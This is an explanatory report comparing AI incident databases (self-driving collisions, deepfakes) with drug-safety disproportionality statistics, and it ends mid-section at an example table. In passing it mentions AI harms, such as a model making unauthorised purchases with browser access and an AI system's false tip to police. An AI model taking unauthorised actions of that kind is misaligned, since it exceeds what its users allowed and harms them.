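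The two series also count different events. A scraped bumper can count as a collision at the DMV but would rarely make the news. The news-based series included incidents in other states and incidents involving Teslas supervised by a human driver. Abraham and colleagues excluded both groups only in a later part of their analysis. Some of the disagreement may therefore come from which events each series counts rather than from missing reports.

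None of these three numbers is an underreporting rate. To get one, researchers would have to look up each DMV collision in the AI Incident Database, much as the Canadian study checked cases of toxic epidermal necrolysis against the national programme. They could do this separately for collisions with and without injuries, to see whether news outlets report the serious ones.

### What changes after dividing by miles

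From December 2020 to November 2024, the period with mileage data, the monthly number of incidents barely changed. The cars drove more, so incidents per million autonomous miles fell by 0.023 a month, or about 1.1 over the four years. Abraham and colleagues attribute the incidents to growth in driving, not to rising danger.

The data support this only weakly. The p-value for the decline was 0.274, which means a trend at least this large would appear about 27% of the time if the true rate were constant. The decline could also reflect reduced news coverage, since journalists may have lost interest in minor incidents as self-driving taxis became familiar. The mileage data cannot distinguish this from an improvement in safety, but an analysis of mandatory collision reports per mile would not depend on news coverage.

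Abraham and colleagues also tested whether informed readers could learn more by reading the news stories than by analysing them statistically. They identified three turning points: Waymo's first incident in California in 2016, Cruise's arrival there in 2022, and the 2023 collision that ended Cruise's operations. They acknowledge that these mark changes in how many cars were on the road, not in how safe each car was. They had already analysed the DMV data, so the test was not blind.

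### Deepfakes, where no independent count exists

Abraham and colleagues studied 296 deepfake incidents between March 2017 and September 2025. They had no equivalent of the DMV reports, so as a stand-in for exposure they used the number of stars, a kind of public bookmark, on eight open-source software projects. They halved the weight of each star every two years. They also adjusted for how often people searched Google for the term "deepfake".

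Raw counts surged in 2023, but the adjusted series shifted upward in March 2022 and stayed high for the remaining 43 months. This result held when the researchers changed the half-life of the stars and several other settings. However, stars may be a poor measure of use, because many people make deepfakes with commercial apps or use free software without starring it. If use grew faster than stars did, the adjusted series would show a rise in risk that never happened.

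Abraham and colleagues also had to make a judgement when labelling those 43 months. Under the full six-phase scheme, deepfakes would have counted as a persistent problem with effective safeguards. They chose the phase without effective safeguards because no intervention had clearly reduced the risk in a lasting way.

Counts like these can also influence the news coverage they are drawn from. Abraham and colleagues describe a blog post from the AI Incident Database that called deepfake fraud "a default business model". Four days later, *The Guardian* ran the headline "Deepfake fraud taking place on an industrial scale, study finds". Such a story could lead editors to look for more cases, which would then enter the database as new incidents.

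### Countries and languages in AI databases

A database that relies on news stories has the same geographical gaps as the news. If a benefits agency in a small country wrongly rejects claims because of a faulty AI system, the event will probably enter an international database only if a journalist reports it and the database's editors or software can find and read the story. The OECD's monitor picks up some events outside English-speaking countries, such as the attempted romance scam in Taiwan, but its list of events cannot show what share it missed in each language.

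Researchers could estimate the number of missing incidents from the overlap between two databases. Suppose one database lists 60 incidents in a country, another lists 50, and 30 appear in both. If the databases collect incidents independently, the total is about 60 × 50 / 30, or 100. But the AI databases draw on much of the same news, so both are likely to miss an incident that no newspaper covered. The true total would then be higher than 100. A source that does not depend on journalists, such as court records or consumer complaints in the local language, would make a better second list.

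Abraham and colleagues recommend regional centres that would train local investigators and give people an anonymous way to report. Tanzania's experience suggests a local programme could increase reporting within a year. The extra reports would also make the country look more dangerous in international totals, so the database would need to record when the programme began.

### What mandatory reporting fixes and what it leaves

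California's rules require reports of a defined event whether or not the press covers it, and they provide the mileage needed to calculate a rate. A requirement also addresses one reason for underreporting found in the surveys, that some health professionals do not report because they have no obligation to. But it does not remove the fear of a lawsuit and could make it worse. Abraham and colleagues suggest legal protection for companies that disclose incidents, including near misses.

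A company can report only the events it knows about. Drug companies must report the suspected reactions they learn of, but they usually rely on patients or doctors to tell them. A self-driving car has sensors that can detect a collision, whereas a chatbot's developer may never learn that a user followed the chatbot's bad advice. Even a company that has the evidence in its own records may discover it late, as Anthropic did with the false tip to the Philadelphia police.

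Automated monitoring helps, but it also misses incidents. Sidhu and colleagues cite an analysis of generative AI cloud services in which people, not automated monitors, reported 38.3% of incidents. In cloud computing, an "incident" is usually a technical failure such as an outage, which should be easier for software to detect than harm to a user. The percentage covers only detected incidents, so it doesn't measure how many both people and monitors missed.

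Required reports can also be incomplete. *Completeness of spontaneously reported adverse drug reactions in 4 databases* cites a US study that counted a report as complete if it gave the patient's age and sex, the date of the event and at least one medical term. Only 41.4% of manufacturers' reports met this standard, compared with 86.2% of those that patients and health professionals sent directly. If an AI law relied only on companies to report, many reports could lack basic details about the person harmed, so regulators would also need a way for that person to report directly.

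Few AI products have a measure of exposure as convenient as miles driven. A regulator could ask for the number of conversations with a chatbot, applicants screened by a hiring system, or actions taken by an agent. Each measure would have flaws like those in the German prescription data, since a conversation about the weather carries less risk than one about a drug overdose. The figures would be most useful if companies broke them down by model version, country, language and type of use. Otherwise, a rise in reports from Spanish speakers could mean that a new version performs badly in Spanish, or only that more people are using it in Spanish.

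## The statistics that find a signal in reports

A regulator cannot calculate a drug's risk from its reports without knowing both how many patients took the drug and what share of their reactions went unreported. But the regulator can compare the drug's reports with those for other drugs. If liver failure makes up 2% of one drug's reports and only 0.5% of all other drugs' reports, the drug deserves a closer look. Statisticians call this comparison disproportionality analysis.

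Staff use the result only to decide which reports to read first. In a draft guideline on EudraVigilance, EMA uses a separate name, "signal of disproportionate reporting", for a drug-event pair that stands out in the statistics.

### Four counts and two ratios

The basic calculation needs only four counts. In an invented database of 100,000 reports, 1,000 involve the drug of interest, and 20 of those mention the event.

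| | Reports with the event | Reports without the event |
|---|---|---|
| Drug of interest | a = 20 | b = 980 |
| All other drugs | c = 480 | d = 98,520 |

Evans, Waller and Davis (2001), in *Use of proportional reporting ratios (PRRs) for signal generation*, compared the share of a drug's reports that concern the event with the same share for the other drugs:

PRR = [a / (a + b)] / [c / (c + d)]

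Here the shares are 2% and 0.48%, and the proportional reporting ratio (PRR) is 4.13. A ratio of 1 would mean that the event makes up the same share of this drug's reports as of the rest.

Evans and colleagues set three minimum criteria for a signal: at least three reports, a PRR of at least 2, and a chi-squared value of at least 4. Chi-squared measures how far the four counts depart from those expected if drug and event were unrelated, and chance alone produces a value of 4 or more in slightly under 5% of such tables. An EMA study used a different rule, which requires at least three reports and a 95% confidence interval that lies entirely above 1. The interval is:

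exp(ln PRR ± 1.96 × √[1/a − 1/(a + b) + 1/c − 1/(c + d)])

In the example it runs from 2.65 to 6.42, so the drug meets both rules.

The reporting odds ratio (ROR) uses the same four counts but compares odds instead of shares:

ROR = (a / b) / (c / d) = ad / bc

It comes to 4.19 here. The two measures are close when the event makes up a small part of the reports, but *The reporting odds ratio and its advantages over the proportional reporting ratio* (2004) argues for the odds ratio because it lets analysts treat the database as a case-control study. Reports of the event are the cases, reports of other events are the controls, and analysts compare how often the drug appears in each group. They must also consider which reports make suitable controls.

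Suppose 480 of the drug's other reports concern a rash it is already known to cause, and 4,520 reports on other drugs concern a rash. The known rash makes the drug unusually common among the controls, so the drug's link to the new problem looks weaker. If the analyst leaves out all 5,000 rash reports, the odds ratio rises from 4.19 to 7.83.

### Correcting for small counts

Regulators calculate these measures for every drug and event in the database. Norén (2005), in *Statistical methods for large scale exploratory analysis of post-marketing drug safety data*, writes that WHO's database then had about 15,000 drug substances and 2,000 reaction terms, which could form 30 million pairs. About 600,000 of those pairs occurred, half of them in no more than two reports.

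To see why small counts cause trouble, it helps to calculate how many reports of a pair would be expected if the drug and the event were unrelated:

expected = (a + b)(a + c) / (a + b + c + d)

In the example, the expected count is 1,000 × 500 / 100,000, or 5. The database has 20 such reports, four times as many. But a pair with one report and an expected count of 0.01 has a ratio of 100, even though one report is very weak evidence. As *Flexible Empirical Bayesian Approaches to Pharmacovigilance for Simultaneous Signal Detection* (2025) explains, the more pairs analysts examine, the more likely at least one will have a high ratio by chance.

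Bate and colleagues addressed this in *A Bayesian neural network method for adverse drug reaction signal generation* (1998), which introduced the information component (IC). The Uppsala Monitoring Centre has used the measure to screen WHO's database since that year, according to Norén. The current formula is:

IC = log₂[(observed + 0.5) / (expected + 0.5)]

An IC of 0 means the observed and expected counts are equal, and each additional point means the ratio has doubled. The example has an IC of log₂(20.5 / 5.5), or 1.90. Adding 0.5 to both counts has little effect on the IC when the counts are large, but pulls it strongly toward 0 when they are small. The pair with a single report has an IC of only 1.56, although its raw ratio of 100 would be 6.64 on the same scale.

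Analysts usually judge a pair by the lower end of its 95% credibility interval, the range that contains the true value with 95% probability under the model. R Documentation's *Information component* calculates this lower bound by finding the point below which 2.5% of a gamma distribution with shape observed + 0.5 and rate expected + 0.5 lies, then taking its log₂. A pair usually counts as a signal if its lower bound is above 0. The example passes with a lower bound of 1.20, but the single report fails with −2.24. Under this formula, a pair with only two reports can never pass, however small its expected count.

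*Drug-associated hyperammonaemia*, a study of VigiBase reports of high ammonia in the blood, used the IC because it is more conservative than the odds ratio and so produces fewer false alarms. Being more conservative also means the IC may miss a real problem that has few reports.

DuMouchel's *Bayesian data mining in large frequency tables* (1999) replaces the fixed correction of 0.5 with one estimated from the data. The method assumes that each pair's count varies randomly around λ × expected, where λ is the pair's true ratio. It also assumes that the values of λ across all pairs follow a mixture of two gamma distributions, which allows for many ordinary pairs and some unusual ones. The analyst fits this mixture to the whole database and then updates it for each pair using that pair's own count. The result is a range of plausible values for λ, which the empirical Bayes geometric mean (EBGM)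 summarises:

EBGM = exp(average of ln λ over its plausible values, weighted by their probability)

A pair with one report gets a score close to what is typical for the database, while the score for a pair with hundreds of reports stays near its own observed ratio. The four counts in the example are not enough to calculate an EBGM, because the correction depends on every other pair.

Since these methods estimate a range, analysts can judge how certain the size of an effect is, as well as whether a pair counts as a signal. *A Review of Statistical Methods for Spontaneous Reporting System Data Mining* (Tan, Markatou and Chakraborty, 2026) gives the example of two pairs that both have an estimated ratio of 1.5. One has an interval from 1.05 to 4.95 and the other from 1.45 to 1.65. Both count as signals, but the size of the effect is much more certain for the second.

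### One event under five terms

These measures treat every term as a separate event, so they depend on how coders have used the vocabulary. Similar complaints cause problems when they fall under several preferred terms, but synonyms under the same preferred term don't.

Suppose coders divide the 500 event reports evenly among five preferred terms. Each term then has 100 reports, four of them for the drug of interest.

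| | One term | Each of five terms |
|---|---|---|
| Reports for the drug | 20 | 4 |
| Expected reports | 5 | 1 |
| PRR | 4.13 | 4.13 |
| 95% interval for the PRR | 2.65 to 6.42 | 1.52 to 11.2 |
| ROR | 4.19 | 4.14 |
| IC | 1.90 | 1.58 |
| Lower bound of the IC | 1.20 | −0.15 |

The PRR stays the same because the split affects all drugs equally. But each term now has so few reports that the lower bound of its IC drops below 0. An analyst who screens with the IC would find no signal in any of the five terms, though the signal was clear before the split.

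The PRR rules are less strict and would still flag all five terms. They would also miss the signal if coders used ten terms, since each would have only two reports for the drug. A rule that can detect a signal split across more terms also flags more chance findings, so changing the rule is a poor substitute for grouping the terms.

A standardised query that includes all five terms recovers the original 20 reports and the original signal, but only if someone has already decided that the terms belong together. *Semantic Similarity-Informed Bayesian Borrowing for Quantitative Signal Detection of Adverse Events* (2025) tests a method that needs no ready-made list. When the method calculates the IC for one preferred term, it also uses evidence from other terms, giving more weight to those with similar meanings. The paper compares it with an ordinary IC analysis and with a method that borrows evidence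 equally from every preferred term in the same high level group. One risk of borrowing is that terms with similar wording can describe quite different conditions, as upper and lower abdominal pain do.

### Two countries with different terms

Inconsistent coding can also create a false signal. Suppose two countries each contribute 50,000 reports to a shared database. Each has 250 reports of the same event, but coders in each country use a different term for it. A drug sold only in the first country has 2,000 reports, 10 of them for the event.

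| Comparison | Drug of interest | Other drugs | PRR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both countries, first country's term only | 10 of 2,000 | 240 of 98,000 | 2.04 |
| First country only | 10 of 2,000 | 240 of 48,000 | 1.00 |
| Both countries, both terms together | 10 of 2,000 | 490 of 98,000 | 1.00 |

Where coders use the term for this event, it appears in 0.5% of the drug's reports and 0.5% of other drugs' reports. The drug seems to double the event's share in the pooled database because half the other drugs' reports come from a country where coders never use the term, which lowers their pooled share to 0.25%.

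The false signal meets all three of the criteria that Evans and colleagues set, with a chi-squared value of 5.1. The IC falls just short of a signal, with a lower bound of −0.10. More data reduces the effect of chance, but it makes a systematic coding difference look more convincing. With ten times as many reports of every kind, the PRR would still be 2.04, but the lower bound of the IC would rise to 0.70, so the IC would also give a false signal.

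Analysts who suspect such a difference can compare reports within each country, as in the second row, but they cannot separate reports by every variable at once. Norén calculates that dividing WHO's database by sex, age group, country and calendar quarter would create 324,000 groups, most of them empty. A shared term avoids the problem without dividing the data.

AI regulators could easily end up in the same position as these two countries. Suppose a company releases an assistant in the United States a year before it does so in Europe. American staff file invented quotations under "fabricated statement", while European staff file them under "misinformation". In any pooled database, the assistant will then look unusually prone to fabricated statements, and the company might face an investigation because of where it launched first.

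### Reporting gaps that cancel out

Van der Heijden, van Puijenbroek and colleagues (2002) showed in *On the assessment of adverse drug reactions from spontaneous reporting systems* that some kinds of underreporting do not affect the odds ratio calculated from reports.

A simplified version of their proof starts with the true numbers of events, A, B, C and D, for the four cells of the table. Let r be the general share of events that people report. Three more factors raise or lower it: g for the drug, h for the event, and k for that particular drug and event together. The database then receives:

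| Cell | Reports received |
|---|---|
| a: drug and event | r × g × h × k × A |
| b: drug, other events | r × g × B |
| c: other drugs, event | r × h × C |
| d: other drugs, other events | r × D |

In the odds ratio ad / bc, the factors r, g and h each appear equally often above and below the line, so they cancel:

ad / bc = k × (AD / BC)

Only k remains. Van der Heijden and colleagues spread each factor symmetrically over the four cells, so the pair's factor appears to the fourth power in their formula, but the conclusion is the same.

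A new drug often attracts more reports of every kind. If the extra reports doubled both numbers in the drug's row of the example, to 40 and 1,960, the odds ratio would still be 4.19. It would also stay at 4.19 if people reported the event twice as often for every drug, but would double to 8.38 if they did so for this drug alone. The PRR behaves almost the same way. It doesn't change when all reports for the drug double, but falls slightly, from 4.13 to 4.06, when reports of the event double for every drug.

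How often people report a side effect can depend on the specific pair of drug and side effect. Van der Heijden and colleagues note that people rarely report hair loss after chemotherapy, because patients and doctors expect it and accept it as part of a necessary treatment. They report it relatively often after terbinafine, an antifungal drug that many patients take for the appearance of their nails. The odds ratio would therefore overstate the link between hair loss and terbinafine and understate the link with chemotherapy. News coverage of one drug and one side effect also distorts the ratio for that pair, and Norén considers this very difficult to correct for.

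The cancellation also hides some real dangers. If a drug doubled the rate of every reaction, its odds ratios would stay the same, just as they would if its users reported everything twice as often. Disproportionality can therefore show that a product causes an unusual mix of harms, but not that it causes more harm overall. It would miss an AI model that became worse at everything to the same degree.

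The cancellation also doesn't remove other explanations for a high ratio. In Dutch reports on patients over 50, signs of heart failure were more common with diuretics, which make the body shed water, than without them (odds ratio 1.58, 95% interval 1.21 to 2.05). Doctors prescribe diuretics for heart failure, so the illness could explain the result. A chatbot designed for people with depression might have a high self-harm ratio for the same reason.

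Comparing two odds ratios can remove some of this bias. Van der Heijden and colleagues split the Dutch reports by whether the patient also took an anti-inflammatory painkiller such as diclofenac. The odds ratio for diuretics and heart failure was 1.29 without the painkiller and 3.04 with it, or about 2.35 times as high. Over- or underreporting of heart failure with diuretics affects both ratios and cancels when one is divided by the other. The comparison fails only if the painkiller changes how readily people report that combination.

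### What takes the place of the drug

To apply these formulas to AI, someone has to decide which reports belong in the top row of the table. A drug's active substance stays the same for decades, even when several companies sell it under different names. But a developer may update an AI model every month, and other companies may build it into products with their own instructions, data and tools.

The choice can determine the result. In an invented database of 2,000 reports about AI products, 58 concern advice to take a dangerous dose of a medicine. Model M runs its developer's chatbot, which has 600 reports, and another company's health app, which has 100. The other 1,300 reports concern products that don't use M, and 26 of those are about dangerous dose advice.

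| What counts as the product | Reports | Dangerous doses | PRR | Lower bound of the IC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model M in both products | 700 | 32 | 2.29 | 0.10 |
| The developer's chatbot | 600 | 12 | 0.61 | −1.45 |
| The health app | 100 | 20 | 10.0 | 1.89 |
| One of ten monthly versions of the app | 10 | 2 | 7.11 | −0.93 |

The problem is in the health app, perhaps because of its instructions or its list of medicines, and replacing the model might not fix it. An analyst who groups reports by model would suspect M, but dangerous doses make up 2% of the chatbot's reports, the same share as for the unrelated products. The chatbot looks safer than average, with a PRR of 0.61, because its comparison group includes the app's reports.

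The bottom row assumes the app's reports are spread evenly over ten monthly versions. Each version has too few reports to pass, so the signal disappears as it did with the five synonyms. Combining all the versions solves this if the fault has been there from the start. If an update introduced the fault, combining them would dilute the signal with reports from earlier versions.

No single definition of the product works for every fault, so reports need enough detail for analysts to group them in several ways. At a minimum, they need to name the base model and its version, the product and its version, and the company that deployed it. Existing templates cover some of this. According to Sidhu and colleagues, the European Commission's template identifies a product by its EU database number, serial or batch number, and software and firmware versions. The OECD's framework includes a question about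 whether several AI systems interacted.

If reports listed the systems a model was interacting with, analysts could adapt the Dutch comparison of diuretics and painkillers. They could calculate the odds ratio between a model and unauthorised purchases twice, once for reports where the model had access to a web browser and once for reports where it did not. If news coverage had inflated both ratios equally, comparing them would still indicate whether the browser made the problem worse.

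### One fault that reaches millions of people

The formulas also treat each report as separate evidence, which is only roughly true for drugs. FDA researchers reviewing reports of low platelet counts after quinine found that 28 of 141 US reports were duplicates, according to Norén. In Norway, one dentist sent several reports with the same date on the same drug and reaction in different patients. Since a few reports can be enough for a signal, one or two duplicates may determine whether there is one.

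AI reports depend on one another much more strongly than drug reports do. Patients differ in age, health and genes, so each patient who reacts to a drug is a partly new test of it. Copies of an AI model are identical, so if an update makes a health app give the wrong dose for one medicine, everyone who asks about that medicine may get the same bad advice. Twenty reports of four such faults contain roughly as much independent evidence as four reports, but the interval formulas treat them as 20 independent reports.

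Without an agreed unit of counting, two databases could support opposite conclusions about the same product. Suppose one faulty update caused all 20 of the app's dangerous doses in the invented database, while the other 38 had separate causes. If the database counts reports, the app's PRR is 10. If it counts faults, the app has one dangerous dose among 81 incidents, and its PRR falls to 0.62.

The company might instead search its logs, find 5,000 users who received the wrong dose, and report every case. The app's PRR would rise to 49, and the extra reports would also distort other products' PRRs. Suppose one of the unrelated products has 100 reports, 10 of them for dangerous doses. Its PRR was 3.96 before the company's search. Afterwards, most of the reports in its comparison group concern dangerous doses, so its PRR drops to 0.14, and the company's conscientious reporting hides a competitor's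 fault.

The AI Incident Database avoids part of this problem by grouping news reports of the same event into one incident. In October 2025 it held 1,200 incidents drawn from 5,300 reports, according to Abraham and colleagues. Their study of self-driving cars, which ends in February of that year, covers 565 reports of 75 incidents. Self-driving cars account for about 11% of the reports but only 6% of the incidents because journalists write more stories about each one, so counting reports would overstate their share of incidents.

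Counting incidents removes repeated news stories, but it gives a fault that harmed one person the same weight as a fault that harmed a million. A database could record an identifier for the underlying fault and the number of people affected. Analysts could then count faults to look for patterns, and count the people affected to judge how serious each pattern is. Often they could assign the identifier only after an investigation, because two users with the same complaint can't know whether the same fault caused both.

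### Too few products to compare

Disproportionality works best when the comparison group contains thousands of drugs, because no single drug has much influence on it. But a few chatbots may account for most AI reports. Norén points out that the ratio of observed to expected reports approaches 1 as one product increasingly dominates a database. If a chatbot has 60% of all reports, its expected count is 60% of the reports of any event. Even if every report of that event concerned the chatbot, the ratio would be only 1 / 0.6, or about 1.67.

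The PRR and odds ratio have no such ceiling, because they leave the product out of its own comparison group. But that group may consist of only two or three competitors. If they halve the share of their reports that involve dangerous advice, the chatbot's PRR doubles, although nothing about the chatbot has changed. And if every company trains its models in a similar way and the models all share a fault, no product stands out.

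A broader comparison group creates a different problem. Tan and colleagues note that some drugs cannot cause some events. A swallowed medicine, for example, cannot cause a reaction at an injection site. AI systems differ from one another even more than drugs do. Suppose 1,000 chatbot reports include 100 about false statements, and one chatbot accounts for 100 of the reports and 10 of the false statements, the same share as the other chatbots. Its PRR is 1. If the database also holds 1,000 reports about self-driving cars, none of which concern false statements, the same chatbot's PRR rises to 2.11, with a 95% interval that starts at 1.13. It now meets the rule from the EMA study only because the comparison group includes cars.

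*The reporting odds ratio and its advantages over the proportional reporting ratio* recommends choosing the controls carefully. For a chatbot, this would mean comparing it only with other chatbots. But that leaves fewer products and reports, which brings back the problem of small numbers.

### When to read the cases one by one

All the signal rules described here require at least three reports. That threshold is reasonable for a rash, but investigators should examine the first AI-assisted attack on a power grid without waiting for a third. Catastrophes are rare, and each may take a different form, so reports of them may never accumulate under one term. Investigators learn more about such events from a detailed account of one case than from any ratio.

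No statistical method would have flagged the false tip to the Philadelphia police, because it was a single event. But a developer can investigate an AI incident by running the same model many times on the same input in an isolated environment, whereas a doctor can rarely justify giving a patient a drug again to see whether a dangerous reaction returns. To do this, the developer must have kept the exact version of the model, its instructions and the records of what it did.

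Case-by-case review is also better when a database has few comparable products or when most reports trace back to one fault. For trends in AI incidents, Abraham and colleagues similarly prefer experts who use the data over automatic triggers based on counts.

Statistics are more useful when there are many reports and none is alarming alone. If a chatbot gives slightly wrong advice about welfare benefits, each user may lose only a small sum, and a reviewer who reads one complaint has little reason to suspect a pattern. A high ratio among thousands of complaints could reveal it. Sidhu and colleagues cite such harms, minor in each case but severe in total, as a reason to collect reports of all incidents, not just serious ones.

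Even then, disproportionality is a substitute for a rate. If a developer shares its conversation counts, a regulator can compare complaints per million conversations before and after an update, without needing other companies' products as a baseline. Unlike the odds ratio, that rate would rise if the model became worse at everything.

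## How well the statistics have worked in practice

Drug safety organisations have screened reports with disproportionality statistics since the late 1990s, so researchers can check the resulting alerts against reactions that regulators later accepted as real. They usually give two scores:

sensitivity = known reactions that the method flags / all known reactions

precision = flagged pairs that are known reactions / all flagged pairs

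If a method flags 400 drug-event pairs, including 60 of 100 known reactions, its sensitivity is 60% and its precision is 15%. Ball and Dal Pan (2022) write in *"Artificial Intelligence" for Pharmacovigilance* that a report-processing system that misses events can miss an important danger, while one that lets in too many adds noise that makes dangers harder to detect.

Both scores depend on the reference set, the list of reactions that researchers treat as real. Some of the 340 apparent false alarms in the example may be real reactions that nobody has confirmed yet, the kind that screening is meant to find. Well-known reactions can also make the test too easy, because doctors recognise and report a side effect more readily once it is on the label. *Recommendations to Enable Broader Use of Real‐World Evidence to Inform Decision‐Making* warns that good results on established reactions may not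 carry over to emerging ones. Only a minority of reference sets include emerging signals and the dates they arose.

The choice of drug-event pairs can also bias a test. *New Adverse Drug Reaction Signals from 2017 to 2021* describes a study of 15 pairs in which disproportionality correlated with the risks found in observational studies. But the study used pairs with well-established evidence for regulatory action in Europe, so both methods were likely to find a link.

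### Earlier warnings in EudraVigilance

EMA's *Validation of statistical signal detection procedures in eudravigilance post-authorization data* (2010) made the test more realistic by checking whether the PRR would have flagged each reaction before the usual methods did. It took 191 products, listed the reactions that regulators had added to the products' official information between September 2003 and March 2007, and applied the PRR to the reports as they had accumulated.

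Of the 405 reactions that counted as medically important, the PRR flagged 217 (54%) before other methods did, by an average of 2.45 years. It flagged another 79 only after other methods had, and did not flag the remaining 109 during the study period. The average lead probably overstates how much sooner regulators could have acted, because the rule required only three reports, which might not have been enough to justify a label change.

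The screening also produced 1,561 alerts that needed further evaluation, or 7.2 for each reaction flagged early. When the researchers reviewed the 188 reactions that the PRR had flagged late or missed, they found a clear explanation for all but 77. They concluded that regulators should use the statistics to supplement established methods.

Sometimes a few detailed reports are more informative than a ratio. *Charting and Sidestepping the Pitfalls of Disproportionality Analysis* (Fusaroli, Sartori and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of the asthma drug montelukast and photosensitivity, an abnormal skin reaction to light. At the end of 2024, VigiBase had 31 such reports, fewer than the 37 expected. The Uppsala Monitoring Centre had nevertheless identified a signal in 2009 from 16 cases in eight countries. In 15 of them, montelukast was the only suspected drug. Four patients recovered after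 they stopped taking it, and the reaction returned in two of them when they took it again.

### The PROTECT comparison

PROTECT, a five-year European project involving regulators and drug companies, tested whether some statistics work better than others. In *Comparison of Statistical Signal Detection Methods Within and Across Spontaneous Reporting Databases*, Candore, Juhlin and colleagues (2015) compared 15 signal rules built from five disproportionality measures. They applied the rules to 220 products in seven databases, four belonging to companies, one to a national authority and two to international organisations. They recalculated the alerts for each month and scored them against a reference set of known reactions.

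No rule was best overall. Performance depended strongly on the alert threshold, but the choice of measure made little difference to the balance of sensitivity and precision that analysts could achieve. A regulator can therefore choose a measure that is easy to calculate and explain, and focus on setting the threshold. Candore and colleagues also found that the same rule could perform quite differently in two databases, so an AI regulator could not assume that a rule tested on drug reports would be as precise on AI incidents.

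Precision fell over a product's lifetime with every method. *Exploring the complexities of disproportionality analysis in pharmacovigilance* attributes this to the growing volume and variety of reports, use by a wider range of patients, and changes in reporting after publicity. Large counts also allow very small differences to pass the test. VigiBase has 512 reports of cough with the blood pressure drug hydrochlorothiazide, only 13% more than the 455 expected, yet Fusaroli and colleagues found that this counts as a statistical signal. Many of these patients also took ACE inhibitors, which are known to cause coughs. Excluding reports that mention ACE inhibitors left 322, against 331 expected, and the signal disappeared.

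EMA's *PROTECT* (2016) also recommended that organisations keep a list of serious events to check systematically. An AI regulator's list could include attacks on power grids.

### Narrow terms and broad groups

*Influence of the MedDRA registered hierarchy on pharmacovigilance data mining results* compared three statistical methods at the level of preferred terms, high level terms and standardised queries. Using the broader groups could increase the share of alerts that were not on the drug's label but had other supporting evidence. However, the alerts were less specific, and staff had to examine the individual terms in each group to see what had caused them.

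Two examples from Fusaroli and colleagues show that broader groups do not always help. One is tisagenlecleucel, a cell therapy for leukaemia that can weaken the immune system. The other is efalizumab, a former psoriasis drug that the researchers checked for peripheral nerve damage.

| Drug | Terms searched | Reports | Expected | Signal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tisagenlecleucel | Respiratory tract infection | 3 | 2 | No |
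| Tisagenlecleucel | A wider group of respiratory infections | 109 | 83 | Yes |
| Tisagenlecleucel | All infections | 659 | 304 | Yes |
| Efalizumab | Peripheral neuropathy | 1 | 9 | No |
| Efalizumab | A wider group of peripheral neuropathies | 23 | 16 | No |

With tisagenlecleucel, coders had divided the infections among terms such as pneumonia and sinusitis, so grouping those terms revealed the signal. With efalizumab, the signal appeared only in searches for two specific nerve disorders, demyelinating polyneuropathy and Guillain-Barré syndrome, because the wider group included many other nerve problems that diluted it. One disorder had 10 reports against 2 expected, and the other had 3 against 0.1.

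Analysts therefore need to search at several levels of detail. If an AI incident database had only the broad term "misinformation", they could miss that an AI legal assistant was repeatedly inventing court cases. Adding a separate term for every kind of invented source could split reports of the same problem among many terms.

### When one product hides another's signal

Masking occurs when reports about one product raise the expected count of an event so much that another product's link to it no longer stands out. Statins, which lower cholesterol, are an established cause of rhabdomyolysis, a dangerous breakdown of muscle. They account for 43% of the rhabdomyolysis reports in VigiBase. Fusaroli and colleagues tested whether these reports had masked a signal for the antidepressant venlafaxine.

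In the 2003 data, 15 reports linked venlafaxine to rhabdomyolysis, fewer than the 23 expected. When the researchers removed all reports of rhabdomyolysis with statins, 14 venlafaxine reports remained but the expected count fell to 6, and that difference was enough for a signal. In the full data, the signal did not appear until 2010. Fusaroli and colleagues chose this case as an illustration, so it does not show how often masking causes such a delay. Severe masking appears to be rare and to affect mainly events that people seldom report.

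Analysts can reduce masking by removing the dominant product and recalculating, but they first have to identify that product. Correcting for another bias can make masking worse. VigiBase had 70 reports of anaemia with tisagenlecleucel against 23 expected, but leukaemia itself causes anaemia. When Fusaroli and colleagues compared only patients whose reports mentioned treatment for leukaemia, they found 33 reports against 36 expected. This doesn't rule out the therapy as a cause, because three other drugs associated with anaemia made up about a third of the new comparison group and could have raised the expected count.

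The same dilemma would arise with chatbots. Comparing a chatbot only with other chatbots avoids a misleading comparison with cars, but one popular chatbot's well-known fault could then hide the same fault in a smaller product.

### Finding duplicates across countries

Duplicate reports make one case look like several pieces of evidence. A patient and a doctor may both report the same reaction, or a follow-up may arrive without a link to the original report. Several companies may also submit the same case after reading about it in a medical journal. To prevent this, EMA runs a central service that reviews the medical literature on companies' behalf. In its first ten years, to July 2025, the service created more than 58,000 cases that several companies might otherwise have entered separately.

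The Uppsala Monitoring Centre has used a program called vigiMatch for more than a decade to find duplicates that still reach VigiBase. It scores each pair of reports on how likely they are to describe the same case. A match on a rarely reported drug raises the score more than a match on paracetamol, and differences between the reports lower it. The first version judged rarity by worldwide reporting rates, which worked poorly in countries whose medicines or reactions differed greatly from the global average, especially during mass vaccination campaigns. If thousands of five-year-olds receive the same vaccine in one week, reports about two different girls with a fever may be nearly identical.

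*A Scalable Predictive Modelling Approach to Identifying Duplicate Adverse Event Reports* (Barrett, Erlanson and colleagues, 2025) presents a new version that uses each country's own reporting rates, extracts dates from the narratives, and has separate models for medicines and vaccines. The researchers tested it on VigiBase data from January 2023, excluding reports on COVID-19 vaccines. They measured precision by having people check a random selection of the pairs of reports it had flagged. They measured sensitivity using duplicates that they or regulators in the United States, the Netherlands, Spain and the United Kingdom had already identified.

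| Version | Precision | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|
| Older vigiMatch | 41% | 24–53% |
| New version, medicines | 54% | 40–86% |
| New version, vaccines | 92% | 80–85% |

At 54% precision, nearly half of the flagged pairs of medicine reports did not count as duplicates, so deleting one report from every pair would remove many real patients from the data. The sensitivity figures may be too high, since the test could include only duplicates that someone had already found.

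An imperfect program for finding duplicate reports is still useful because people can quickly check each pair it suggests. *Trust but Verify* (Ball, Talal and colleagues, 2024) reports that FDA's safety reviewers accepted a tool for finding duplicates but were sceptical of one that judged whether a drug had caused the event.

AI incident databases could adapt the scoring method to news stories in different languages. Two stories that name a popular chatbot might easily describe different incidents, but two that name the same local benefits system probably describe the same one. The method would need separate rates for each country, because a system that is rare worldwide may account for most of the incidents in the country that uses it.

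### Results by country

Subgrouping by age, country or continent improved precision more than the other subgroupings PROTECT tested. In subgrouping, analysts calculate a separate result for each group and look for a signal in any of them. *Advancing regulatory science, advancing regulatory practice* reports that subgrouping by age and country also performed better than stratification, in which analysts calculate expected counts within each group but combine them into one adjusted result.

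An invented example illustrates the difference between the two methods.

| | Reports | Expected | IC | Lower bound of the IC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Country A | 10 | 4 | 1.22 | 0.19 |
| Country B | 10 | 16 | −0.65 | −1.68 |
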